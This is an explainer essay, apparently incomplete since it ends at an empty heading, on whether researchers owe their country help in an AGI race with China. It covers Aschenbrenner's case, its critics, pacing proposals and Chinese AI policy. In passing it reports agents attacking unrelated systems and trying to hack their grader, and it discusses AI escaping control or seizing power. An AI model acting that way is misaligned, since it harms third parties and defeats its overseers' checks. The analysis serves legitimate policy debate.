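# Do AI Researchers Have a Patriotic Duty to Help Their Country Win the AGI Race?

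## The argument for a patriotic duty

The argument that AI researchers have a patriotic duty is roughly that the most advanced AI will determine which countries hold power and a hostile state is trying to build it first, so researchers who can help their own country build it sooner ought to do so. A patriotic duty here means a moral obligation to one's own country beyond what one owes to people in general.

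Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work a skilled person can. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human at almost every intellectual task. People who expect superintelligence to arrive soon after AGI usually reason that AGI could do AI research itself, so each generation of systems would help build a better one. They call this process an intelligence explosion. An AGI race is a competition in which a state or company develops AI mainly to reach AGI before a rival does. Writers who use the phrase nearly always have the United States and China in mind.

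The best-known version of the argument is *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays that Leopold Aschenbrenner released on 4 June 2024. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control systems smarter than people. People in Silicon Valley had talked for years about a government crash programme for superintelligence, and *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study that drew on interviews with more than 100 specialists, credits Aschenbrenner's essays with taking the idea into the mainstream. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, questioned the assumptions behind Aschenbrenner's forecast of AGI by 2027.

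### Aschenbrenner's case

Aschenbrenner first argues that superintelligence would give its holder a lead large enough to overpower every rival, militarily or economically. In Situational Awareness, he illustrates this with the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, roughly matched the American-led coalition in troops and tanks, and had ample time to dig in. But the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead, with guided munitions, early stealth aircraft, and better sensors and tank sights. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 dead and over 3,000 tanks.

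Aschenbrenner supposes that billions of automated scientists would make a century of military progress in less than a decade. At that rate, a lead of two or three years would equal the two or three decades that separated the armies in the 1991 Gulf War. He expects the advantage to hold even against nuclear weapons, because better sensors might locate submarines, swarms of tiny drones might sabotage launchers, and robot factories might produce thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile. If the intelligence explosion is fast enough, he thinks a lead of months might suffice.

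The Gulf War supports only part of this argument. It shows what a 25-year gap in fielded weapons can do to an army, but not how fast AI would open such a gap. The coalition had also built its weapons and trained its crews before the fighting started, whereas a country with a lead in AI research would still have to build the weapons and train its forces to use them. Aschenbrenner grants that unknown frictions could slow things down. He replies that robots would speed up the factories as well, but this is a further prediction that needs its own support.

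In 2024 Aschenbrenner rated Chinese models as comparable at best to the second tier of American ones, but he saw a clear way for China to catch up by outbuilding the United States and stealing its algorithms. China could already make 7-nanometre chips, the same generation as Nvidia's A100, and he put Huawei's AI chip at only two to three times worse than Nvidia's for the money. He thought electricity would constrain the largest computing clusters more than chips would, and over the previous decade China had added about as much generating capacity as the entire United States has. He thought American know-how was worth as much as a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times larger, and that Chinese spies could take it almost at will. They might also copy the finished model, since a trained AI system is a large file of numbers.

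Most of this argument is conditional. Aschenbrenner writes about what the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) will do once it "wakes up to AGI", and he says he does not know its intentions. He fears that a one-party state could use AGI to make its rule permanent. Robotic police that never disobey and AI systems that screen every citizen for dissent could remove the threat of the coups and revolts that have ended past dictatorships.

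Researchers who worry about AI safety might accept all that and still see a race as the worst way to build a dangerous technology. Aschenbrenner's answer depends on the size of the lead. He expects a country two months ahead to rush through the intelligence explosion for fear of being overtaken. A country two years ahead can use part of its lead for safety, for example by pausing for six months to check that its systems are under control, or by moving computing power from making them stronger to making them safe. He thinks a treaty is too fragile to secure that time, because a signatory that cheated for a few months could win outright. He would offer China a deal only once an American victory was clearly coming. The United States would promise non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits, and China would accept safety rules and limits on proliferation. His argument assumes that the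 leading country would give up some of its lead for safety, but a government that believes months are decisive has a strong reason not to.

Aschenbrenner expected the US government to be leading this effort, which he calls The Project, by 2027 or 2028. In the chapter of Situational Awareness with that title, he imagines the leading companies agreeing, more or less voluntarily, to merge their work, Congress appropriating trillions of dollars, and a core team of a few hundred researchers moving to a secure site. He thinks formal nationalisation might be unnecessary and compares the likely arrangement to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He would like the Senate to confirm the key officials. Allied democracies would join, and other countries would receive civilian benefits in exchange for giving up their own superintelligence projects.

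### The passages on duty

*Situational Awareness* is a long work, but it uses the language of obligation in only a few lines. The chapter on The Project ends by addressing those who "get the call" to join: "it will be our duty to serve the free world—and all of humanity." The chapter on competition with China says that companies "have a duty to work with the intelligence community and the military". The closing chapter, *Parting Thoughts*, contains the broadest demand, "American AI labs must put the national interest first", and the hope that some readers will take what is coming as "a solemn call to duty".

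These sentences name different beneficiaries. Serving the free world and all of humanity is close to a cosmopolitan aim, under which people everywhere count equally and nationality alone does not determine whom to serve. Putting the national interest first is a patriotic demand in the ordinary sense. Aschenbrenner can combine the two because he believes that an American lead protects everyone else. A reader who doubts this has to choose between the two aims.

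Aschenbrenner also says of The Project that "my main claim is not normative, but descriptive". He predicts that the government will step in whether or not anyone likes it. But even if a government project is inevitable, it doesn't follow that anyone is obliged to join it. He does offer reasons for wanting the project, and the lines about duty are plainly normative. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a reply from July 2024, rejects the descriptive label. It calls the series "performative" and an example of securitisation, which means presenting an issue as a threat to survival and so justifying exceptional measures. If officials and researchers act on the forecast of a race, they help to bring the race about. The objection has some force because Aschenbrenner predicts a national mobilisation and, in the same chapter, urges that it begin early.

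Researchers who accepted this duty would give up a good deal. Aschenbrenner lists extreme vetting, constant monitoring, work inside a SCIF (a facility secured for classified material) and "reduced freedom to leave". Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs* adds regular integrity tests, strict limits on what each person may know, sign-off by several people before anyone runs code, and the government's power to threaten leakers with prison. Aschenbrenner reasons that no company will accept such restrictions alone, because a precaution that slows its research by a tenth makes it lose ground to its American competitors. But he argues that the country does better with 90 per cent of its research speed and its secrets intact than at full speed with everything stolen.

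### Four premises

Aschenbrenner never sets his case out as a formal argument. Put in order, it needs something like these premises:

1. AGI gives a decisive advantage to whoever reaches it first.
2. A hostile rival is racing for AGI and could win.
3. A win by one's own country makes the world safer.
4. Researchers owe their work to the state.

If all four premises hold, researchers ought to help their country win. But people who accept one premise often reject another. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that Chinese policymakers do not have AGI as their goal (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, 2026). More than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government in 2026 for the means to slow the race, which is hard to reconcile with the view that winning it quickly is the safe course.

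The premises also depend on one another. Aschenbrenner's case for a large lead and his case against treaties both assume that a short head start can be decisive. If a head start gave less of an advantage, coming second would be less frightening and an agreement would be easier to keep. Because the argument refers to "one's own country", a researcher in Beijing could make it for China, unless the safety of a win depends on the winner being a democracy, as Aschenbrenner thinks it does. He argues that nobody knows what the right values are, so the world should be led by systems that can correct their mistakes. He says his reason is not simply that "our values are better".

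### Why researchers might owe their work to the state

Even if the first three premises are true, a particular engineer could still be free to stay at home or work on something else. Defenders of a duty have offered three grounds for the last step.

One argument for the duty appeals to consequences. If freedom is at stake and a few hundred people can affect the outcome, those people have a strong reason to help. Aschenbrenner mostly argues this way, and estimates that perhaps a few hundred people in the world understood what was coming. But the argument is only as strong as its forecasts, and it has no special connection to citizenship. A Norwegian or Brazilian researcher who believed the forecasts would have the same reason to join the American effort as a Californian, and an American who thought the race itself was the main danger would have a reason to refuse.

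In *The Technological Republic*, Alex Karp, chief executive of the data-analysis and defence contractor Palantir, and his colleague Nicholas Zamiska argue instead that American technology companies owe the United States a "moral debt" because they could not have risen without it. They say that a partnership between government and industry paid for the research behind pharmaceuticals, rockets and satellites, and that the software industry grew out of the same partnership. In their account, an "engineering elite" then put its talent into apps and social media and left defence to others. In April 2026 Palantir restated the book's case in a 22-point manifesto on X, which drew 32 million views within days (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Palantir published a mini manifesto calling some cultures 'harmful' and 'middling'*).

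A debt of this kind depends on nationality, whereas the argument from consequences does not. Such a debt would bind American engineers even if China had no interest in AGI, and it would not bind a Norwegian. It is also less specific to AGI. Karp and Zamiska want technology companies to build AI weapons and contribute to defence generally, and an engineer might repay the country in many ways without working on AGI. They object to employee protests like the one that led Google in 2018 not to renew its contract for Project Maven, a military AI programme. Palantir took over that work, so the company has a commercial interest in the duty they describe. Critics of the idea disagree about whether people can inherit a debt for public spending they never asked for.

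The last argument appeals to democratic authority. Aschenbrenner argues that a society which puts its armed forces under elected government should do the same with what may become its most powerful weapon. He warns that the head of a private company with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the state. Courts, constitutions and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained governments for centuries, he argues, while AI companies' special governance structures "collapsed the first time they were tested". He is presumably referring to the OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023. He wants the government in charge "regardless of the Administration".

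This is a serious argument about who should have authority, but it gives much weaker support for a duty to serve. Most democracies keep the army under civilian command and still let citizens decide whether to join it in peacetime. Karp and Zamiska come closer to supporting such a duty, since they also suggest that the United States should consider moving away from an all-volunteer force. The argument for deferring to democratic institutions also becomes weaker if those institutions do. Amodei (2026) warns in *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI tools need so few people to operate them that a democratic government could bypass the safeguards that keep its army and intelligence services from turning on its own population. He adds that some democracies are already letting those safeguards erode.

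### How officials and companies took up the appeal

In November 2024, five months after *Situational Awareness*, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) proposed something close to The Project. Congress created the Commission in 2000 to report on the security implications of trade with China. USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, and listed this first among the ten proposals it considered most important. It recommended multi-year contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a "DX" rating, which would give the project's suppliers top priority under the Pentagon's ordering system. The Commission described AGI as surpassing "the sharpest human minds at every task", a standard closer to superintelligence.

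All 12 commissioners voted for the report, but they voted on its 32 recommendations together. Commissioner Jacob Helberg, who also advised Palantir's chief executive, defended the proposal in a Reuters interview carried by ThePrint, saying "China is racing towards AGI". The recommendation placed no duty on individuals, and companies would take part under contract.

The Commission can only advise, and its public emphasis has since shifted. Axios (2025) interviewed two commissioners, Randall Schriver and Michael Kuiken, about the AGI project in February 2025. That November, USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) proposed a different national goal, "Quantum First" by 2030, and left one recommendation on advanced technology competition to a classified annex. In March 2026, USCC's *Two Loops* (2026) repeated the 2024 definition of AGI but focused on the risk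 that China could build an advantage from factory data and open models even if export controls kept it short of computing power for training.

By August, Kuiken, now vice chair, was calling a national data strategy the Commission's most important recommendation, according to *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷：中国占尽优势，咱也得搞* (2026), the Shanghai news site 观察者网's account of a Reuters story. The Commission released its latest report, with 30 recommendations, on 18 November 2026. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) identified AI, chips and data security as the report's focus.

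Among the companies, Anthropic has developed the case for a democratic lead most fully. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed an "entente strategy" in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Under this strategy, a coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, scale up quickly and deny its adversaries chips and chipmaking equipment. Amodei describes the coalition's resulting military superiority as a stick, and a share in the benefits of powerful AI as a carrot for countries that back its strategy of promoting democracy. Eventually, he argues, its opponents would do better to accept the bargain than to compete. The physicist Max Tegmark replied in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the strategy works against America's security interests.

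Amodei shares Aschenbrenner's view of what is at stake but wants firmer limits on AI's domestic use. In his January 2026 essay he supports using AI for national defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries", and he rules out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda. He says Anthropic supplies AI to American and allied defence and intelligence agencies because of the threat from autocracies, cooperation that Aschenbrenner had called a duty.

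Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper published in May 2026, estimates that American models are at least several months ahead of Chinese ones. It argues that tighter chip controls, together with action against the large-scale copying of American models' outputs, could extend that lead to between 12 and 24 months by 2028. Like Aschenbrenner, it argues that a larger lead would help safety, because with Chinese laboratories close behind, companies would feel pressure to release models without proper testing and governments would hesitate to regulate. Anthropic is warier than he is of the word "race", because it suggests a finish line where one side wins for good. The company expects a continuing contest, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a single decisive advantage. The paper addresses its proposals to policymakers and does not say that researchers have a duty to work for anyone. Anthropic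 also competes with the Chinese companies that its proposals would hold back.

OpenAI moved further from its original position. In its 2018 charter, it said its primary fiduciary duty was to humanity and promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. In July 2024 Altman wrote in the *Washington Post* that the world faced a choice between a democratic vision of AI, led by the United States and its allies, and an authoritarian one. That November OpenAI published a blueprint for American AI strategy, and it was also calling for more government funding for AI. In 2025 it offered to help other governments build what it called "democratic AI". The charter's test was the values and caution of whoever was ahead, with no mention of nationality, so a careful Chinese project could in principle have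 met it. The two positions can still coincide if the safest project is in a democracy.

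## Would winning the race make the world safer?

The argument for a patriotic duty assumes that winning the race would bring a decisive advantage and make the world safer. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that winning would bring a decisive advantage, and argue that a race would be a mistake even if it did.

### What a race assumes

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define racing as making decisions about AI mainly to reach AGI first. A racing country avoids rules that would slow its own companies and tries to slow its rivals. Its leaders need to believe that AGI is feasible soon, that it would give a decisive advantage to whoever controls it, that their country's security depends on who gets that advantage, and that a rival is racing or probably will. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum assume all of this while describing the dangers of a race.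 They then dispute that AGI would give a decisive advantage and that a rival is already racing.

They mainly argue against the view that racing serves a country's own interests. To support racing on moral grounds, someone who counts people everywhere equally would also have to believe that the country's win would be much better for the world than its rival's.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple two-country game to show how their arguments change the choice. The table gives one country's payoffs, and the numbers only rank the outcomes.

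| | Neither races | Only this country races | Both race | Only the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The view of racing's advocates | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After adding the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting the decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The advocates treat the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. If the benefits of cooperation are included, the race becomes a stag hunt, in which each country does best by holding back if the other does too.

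The last change matters most. Before that change, a country never does worse by racing than by holding back. If its rival holds back, it gets 3 either way, and if its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. So doubts about the prize and fears about the dangers aren't enough to justify holding back without some prospect of cooperation. Even in the stag hunt, a country that is confident its rival will race does better by racing too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a country should do if its rival is certain to race, because they think no rival is certain to do so.

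### Dangers for the winner

They count an event as catastrophic if it kills at least 100 million people or is comparably bad, and they describe several ways AGI could cause one. AI systems might seize power to pursue goals nobody meant them to have. A small group might use obedient systems to dominate the world, or a country about to lose the race might start a war to stop its rival from winning. Repeated disruptions might add up to a collapse. Companies and governments might hand over one decision after another to AI because those that refused would fall behind.

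Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as their designers or users intend, directly addresses only the first of these dangers. The others require laws, agreements and institutions, and a better model can't make a parliament deliberate much faster. A race also encourages secrecy, which makes public oversight harder.

A lead in AGI could increase the risk of nuclear war. Aschenbrenner expects the leading country to be able to neutralise its rivals' nuclear deterrents. A government that believes, even mistakenly, that a rival is close to this capability has a reason to put its missiles on higher alert or to attack while it still can.

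*The Manhattan Trap* (2024), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that the assumptions that motivate a race to superintelligence also make it self-defeating. If superintelligence would let one state overpower all the others, that state's rivals have reason to attack before it is finished. A technology strong enough to defeat a great power might also be strong enough to escape its developers' control, especially if they are in a hurry. And the few people in command of it could overwhelm the checks and balances of the democracy they were supposed to protect.

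The argument is more convincing about the risk of war than about the risk of losing control. A system could be powerful enough to defeat an army and still follow orders, so we can't infer from its power how likely its owner is to lose control of it. The risk of a preventive attack is harder to dismiss because it depends on what the rival believes.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, disputes the assumption that the winner would control its superintelligence. In *Control Inversion* (2025), he argues that superintelligence would absorb its builder's power instead of adding to it. He defines control as the ability to understand what a system is doing, change its goals, limit its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down. He thinks people would lose any contest for control with a system faster and more capable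 than they are. Even a well-meaning system, he argues, would think too fast and too deeply for its overseers to do much more than approve its advice. If he is right, no country can win the race in the sense that Aschenbrenner's argument requires.

One reply is that people already delegate to experts who know far more than they do, and stay in charge because they can dismiss those experts. That works with AI only if the AI accepts dismissal. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. The damage was small. The incident is good evidence that developers don't reliably control the systems they have now, but weaker evidence for Aguirre's claim that they never could.

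Advocates of speed also argue that it helps safety, because researchers learn more about alignment from powerful models than from weak ones, and powerful models can help with the research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant some of this, but point out that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models. They would then get less safety work done at every level of capability. Tests for dangerous behaviour also lose much of their value if the race prevents a developer from stopping when its model fails one.

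Aschenbrenner wants a long lead so that the leader can afford to stop, but his critics doubt that a race would produce one.

### Whether a lead would be decisive

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suspect that people who expect a decisive advantage imagine a threshold beyond which one country's AI defeats anything weaker. Progress may be smoother than that. If AI capabilities came in numbered levels, a country at level 30 might overpower one at level 15 but not one at level 29. The outcome would depend on the size of the gap, and they give several reasons why a large gap would be hard to open. Followers can train their models on the leader's outputs, which takes fewer resources than repeating the leader's research. Spies can steal the model itself. A rival that saw defeat coming could sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.

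An intelligence explosion might still open a large gap. They answer that such rapid progress would also make people more likely to lose control of the systems, in which case no country would have the advantage. They admit that none of these points is conclusive, since better security could prevent theft, for example.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) adds that "leading in AI" can mean many things. The United States might have the best model while China uses AI in more of its factories, vehicles and hospitals. Drones need minerals, components, production lines and trained units as well as AI. He thinks a lead matters when it creates a specific gap, such as the ability to launch cyberattacks that the other side can't detect or recover from. His argument makes the decisive advantage less certain, though that kind of cyber advantage could be extremely serious.

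### A ban or a deterrent

People who reject a race for these reasons disagree about the alternative. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has worked on AI risk since the early 2000s, holds that no country should build superintelligence. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and president Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction, whoever built it. On this view, an American win is no better than a Chinese one, and it is wrong to help either country win. MIRI researchers have drafted an international agreement that would limit the size of training runs and require monitoring of large collections of AI chips.

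The main objection is that a ban has to bind every capable state, including those whose leaders think the danger is exaggerated. It would also get harder to enforce as chips and algorithms improve, because developers could do more with less hardware and inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller facilities. MIRI replies that a difficult ban is better than extinction, but this is persuasive only to people who roughly share its estimate of the risk.

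*Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that if a rival tried to build AI that could dominate them, states would sabotage the project covertly, attack it with cyberweapons and, as a last resort, strike its data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. They think a national crash project like the one Aschenbrenner proposed would invite these attacks, so they prefer deterrence, though they still want the United States to compete in chips and military uses of AI.

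Deterrence of this kind could escalate into war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that a well-defended project might resist hacking and covert sabotage, which would leave missiles as the only credible threat. A government might then bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed its rival was training a dangerous system there. Deterrence would also require each side to believe the other took superintelligence seriously enough to attack. They still think deterrence might buy some time for an agreement, and they don't claim to know whether it is riskier than a race.

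### A worked example

The small calculation below uses invented numbers to illustrate the choice between racing and pacing. Pacing means limiting how fast AI capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development.

Suppose racing brings a 20 per cent chance of a catastrophe that ruins everyone. If there is no catastrophe, the racing country has an 80 per cent chance of beating its rival. Pacing lowers the chance of catastrophe to 10 per cent, but also lowers that chance of winning to 60 per cent. A win counts as 1, a catastrophe as 0 and a rival's win as *v*.

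- Racing scores 0.8 × (0.8 + 0.2*v*), or 0.64 + 0.16*v*.
- Pacing scores 0.9 × (0.6 + 0.4*v*), or 0.54 + 0.36*v*.

The two are equal when *v* is 0.5. With these numbers, racing is better only if a rival's win is worth less than half as much as one's own.

That threshold is very sensitive to the risk of catastrophe. If racing brought a 30 per cent chance of catastrophe, it would be better only when *v* was below about 0.09. At 15 per cent, the threshold would be about 0.74. Nobody can estimate these risks to within a few percentage points, so researchers can't use a calculation like this to decide what to do. But it does clarify where Aschenbrenner and MIRI disagree. Aschenbrenner fears a permanent dictatorship and would choose a low *v*. MIRI's argument is about the risk of catastrophe, and if that risk is high enough, *v* hardly matters.

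Patriotism can also affect *v*, since someone who cares mainly about fellow citizens may value a rival's win less than a cosmopolitan would. The example also treats the rival's behaviour as fixed, but racing might provoke the rival to race harder, and a more careless rival could make catastrophe more likely if it got ahead.

### What researchers asked for in 2026

In July 2026, employees of the frontier AI companies, which build the most advanced systems, published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort to build "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", because AI might soon automate AI research, and progress might then become too fast for people to understand or control the results. They added that no company or country wants to slow down alone.

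The original 1,171 signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, and Amodei. By mid-September nearly 1,400 people had signed, according to *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026).

The signatories asked only for the means to slow down, and they set no date or threshold for using them. Some went further in their personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and called for coordination to slow it. Christian Ryan, who works at Anthropic and is not an American, supported a US-backed effort for the sake of both "the liberties of the free world" and everyone's prosperity. A signatory could still want the United States to stay ahead, but signing the statement is hard to reconcile with a duty to go as fast as possible.

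Amodei did call for a slowdown, in September. He wrote that AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. After the attacks by OpenAI's agents, he worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
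2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes coordination difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step without waiting for its competitors. Amodei thought that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if researchers spent it on alignment, and that the United States could keep its lead under coordinated pacing. But as Bauschard summarises his position, democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party.

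These positions are in some tension. In May, Anthropic had put the American lead at several months or more, which may be much less than a year or two. If so, either China would also have to slow down or the lead would have to grow first. Bauschard also objects that Amodei warns AI may escape human control, yet expects China's AI to be an obedient weapon of the Chinese state when he describes the danger of a Chinese lead. Amodei does say that Chinese projects would run alignment risks too, but then the military threat applies only if those projects avoid the risks.

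*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, defends the American lead but not maximum speed. It repeats the three steps and calls for legislation. Its proposals include testing, audits and a speed limit to prevent AI from taking over its own development entirely. Amodei rejects a full pause because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and he wants the United States to seek agreement with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

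Other critics objected to Amodei's own position in the race. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argued that the industry shouldn't regulate itself, and noted that Anthropic was winning the competition Amodei wanted to slow. Amodei thinks a leading company can move others towards safer practices, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that it also pushes them to build superintelligence sooner.

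On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, gave researchers more direct advice in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. If safety-minded staff follow it, the companies lose people they need, but also the employees most likely to object from the inside. Amodei relies on the opposite strategy. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies usually take notice.

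### The case against slowing down

The best argument against pacing is that a lost lead might never come back. If AI speeds up AI research, a small lead could grow every month, and a country that fell behind could not catch up by trying harder later, whereas a country that went too fast could still slow down once it was safely ahead. And if the rival cared less about safety, an American slowdown would leave the most dangerous stage of development to the less careful side. Even people who think the risks are large can accept this argument.

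Countries would also find it hard to tell whether a rival is keeping an agreement. Inspectors can find a large data centre but could miss a better algorithm, which may be only a few pages of code. Aschenbrenner therefore expects arms control for superintelligence to be less stable than nuclear arms control, where an extra hundred warheads change little between countries that already have thousands. Leicht and Singer describe the science of verification as being at an early stage. Leicht adds that an agreement would barely reduce the risk if even one major developer ignored it.

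Lastly, a slowdown may help Beijing. Leavy (2026) argued this in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* and thought President Trump's instincts were right. In September, two days after Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk called for a slower pace, Trump told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He spoke of a "sick conspiracy" against AI and said the United States must keep its lead over China (CNA, 2026, *Trump blasts 'sick conspiracy' against AI as warnings mount*). He said the only guardrail AI needed was "a strong and smart president" (Chitwood, 2026, *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed*).

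Chinese state media called the proposed slowdown an American strategy of containment (Hsiao 2026, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*). Trump and Chinese state media may each be right about a different kind of slowdown. China would gain ground if only American companies slowed down, but the United States might stay ahead indefinitely if both countries slowed down together. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib 2026) argues that China will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that Washington will have to threaten to throttle China's progress to get a mutual one.

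These are strong objections to slowing down alone or on trust. They are much weaker against the July statement, because its signatories asked for the tools that would make an agreement less risky. The argument about a lost lead is also incomplete, because a catastrophe would be just as hard to reverse. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei answered in November that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

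The US government has so far chosen voluntary measures. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord with Trump that calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding", and Amodei called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The White House also took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but by 2 October Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, 2026, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*). A hotline would let each country warn the other about an accident, but a pacing agreement would require each to check what the other is training.

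## Is China racing, and what do Chinese researchers say?

Whether China would join a pacing agreement depends partly on what it is trying to build. The case for a patriotic duty also depends on China's aims, because its second premise is that a hostile rival is racing for AGI and could win.

### What Beijing is pursuing

Many China specialists say the Chinese government cares more about spreading AI through the economy than about reaching AGI first. Chan, the Brookings specialist who testified to Congress in April 2026, said the national "AI Plus" programme aims to put AI into manufacturing, healthcare, scientific research, education and government services. The goal is to integrate AI across 90 per cent of the economy by 2030, according to VandeHei's *Inside China's mind on AI* (2026). In December, Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) reported an official estimate that AI had already reached over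 80 per cent of China's key industries. That figure shows what officials want to measure, but not how much work AI does, because a penetration rate can count a firm with one chatbot.

Beijing has domestic reasons for these priorities. China's population has shrunk for four years in a row, which VandeHei thinks helps explain the interest in robots. Unitree, a Chinese robot maker, said it built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025.

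Chinese companies also work hard on efficiency because American export controls limit their access to advanced chips. Many of their models use a "mixture of experts" design, which runs only part of the model for each piece of text and so needs less computing power. The companies also release many of their best models for anyone to download. Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

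A state race to AGI would probably look more like The Project, with computing power concentrated in a few places, results kept secret and other goals pushed aside. China's spending doesn't match that description well. Alibaba, one of its largest AI companies, plans to invest more than $53 billion over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. Chan concludes that the United States would have the decisive advantage if computing power and a race to AGI were all that mattered.

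### The evidence for a race

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, agrees that China is ahead in spreading AI through society but denies that China has played down AGI. It finds that China pursues both goals at once and funds several routes to AGI, including large language models, brain-inspired systems and AI that learns through robots.

Official language has also changed. In March 2026 the government's 15th Five-Year Plan called for China to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence". The Chinese term can also mean general-purpose AI, and could safely be read that way when Beijing used it in 2017. But the new plan lists AGI separately from general-purpose models, as Qian points out in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*. Still, the plan's executive summary leaves AGI out, and Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled",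 meaning its leaders are interested in AGI but not convinced it should come before everything else.

Several companies are much more explicit. DeepSeek and Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, have both named AGI as a goal, and Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). Founders have commercial reasons to talk this way, and Z.ai's chief executive gave one of his best-known interviews on the subject shortly before the company went public. What the companies build is better evidence. In February 2026 MiniMax, which other Chinese companies regard as purely commercial, said AI was writing 80 per cent of its new code. A state-backed laboratory in Shanghai reported that its system, which it called a "self-evolving closed loop", had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. Neither used the term "recursive self-improvement",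 as American laboratories do for AI that improves itself without human help, so Qian warns against judging China's ambitions by how often its officials and executives mention AGI.

Government funding is harder to interpret. Robotics is a key target of a new $138 billion national venture capital fund, and many Chinese scientists believe AGI will require a body that can learn from the physical world. But robots would also help China because it is running short of workers.

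Of China's AI policies, its chip policy looks most like a national mobilisation, and Chan compares it to the Manhattan Project. Chinese-made chips took 41 per cent of the country's AI chip market in 2025, while Nvidia alone held 90 per cent or more before 2023. Chinese manufacturers hope to raise advanced production from 20,000 to 100,000 wafers within one to two years. Beijing sped up this effort after American export controls cut off its supply, and losing that supply would have been a good reason to do so even if nobody in China believed in AGI. But China could use its own chips to start a race later.

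China's armed forces have also long wanted AI for both attack and defence. But drones and cyberattacks don't require AGI, so this interest is evidence of an arms competition and only indirect evidence of a race to AGI.

The evidence suggests that some Chinese companies are racing, or would be if they had the chips, while the state supports them without having organised the country around reaching AGI first. That makes the second premise weaker than Aschenbrenner's argument needs, but doesn't refute it. VandeHei puts China's best models only about half a year behind, and the Chinese government could take over a successful company's work. American policy may also affect what Beijing decides. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics that if Chinese leaders thought American companies were close to AGI, they might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage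 became lasting.

### What Chinese scientists have asked for

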